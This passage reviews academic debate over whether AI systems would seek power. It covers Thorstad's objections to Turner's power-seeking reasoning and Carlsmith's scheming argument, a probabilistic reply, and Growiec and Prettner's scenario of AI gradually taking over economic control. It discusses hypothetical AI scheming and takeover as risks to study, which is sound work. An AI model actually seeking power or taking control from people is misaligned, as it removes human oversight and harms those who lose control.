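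His next objection is that the problem would be too easy to fix. One could replace the single off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland has eight states and the room still has two, the highest reward lies in Dreamland in 80% of the possible arrangements, so Turner's reasoning implies that most agents would go there. The reply that a clever agent would see the eight states as much the same relies on what the agent cares about rather than on the number of states.

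The last objection is that the possible rearrangements of an agent's values are little evidence of the values it has. Thorstad's example is that he would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more arrangements of his values in which he would harm her, but it doesn't make him any more likely to do so. Garfinkel had made the same point with his toy car, which is no harder to train when it has more speeds available. The objection also weakens Carlsmith's argument from the number of goals that would lead to scheming, unless there is some reason to think that the chance of training producing a type of goal is proportional to the number of goals of that type.

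The best reply to Thorstad is that Carlsmith's premise requires only that *some* deployed systems seek power in harmful ways, so the tendency can be rare and still matter if there are many systems. If developers deploy 100 systems and each independently has a 2% chance of being dangerous in this way, the chance that at least one is dangerous is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. This calculation is simplified. Real systems wouldn't be independent, because a few companies train most of them by similar methods, and a single dangerous system would still have to overcome people and all the other systems. Carlsmith doesn't need a proof either, because his estimate of a little over 10%, unlike a forecast of near-certain extinction, allows for a large chance that Thorstad is right about how AI will behave.

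Growiec and Prettner describe how AI could take over without seeking power. Companies that let AI make their decisions will cut costs and move faster, and competitors that keep people in charge will have to follow or lose business. People could eventually hand over control of the economy this way. Whether that would be a catastrophe depends on what the AI systems then do with that control, so even this argument requires their goals to be badly wrong. Thorstad says nobody has adequately defended that claim.
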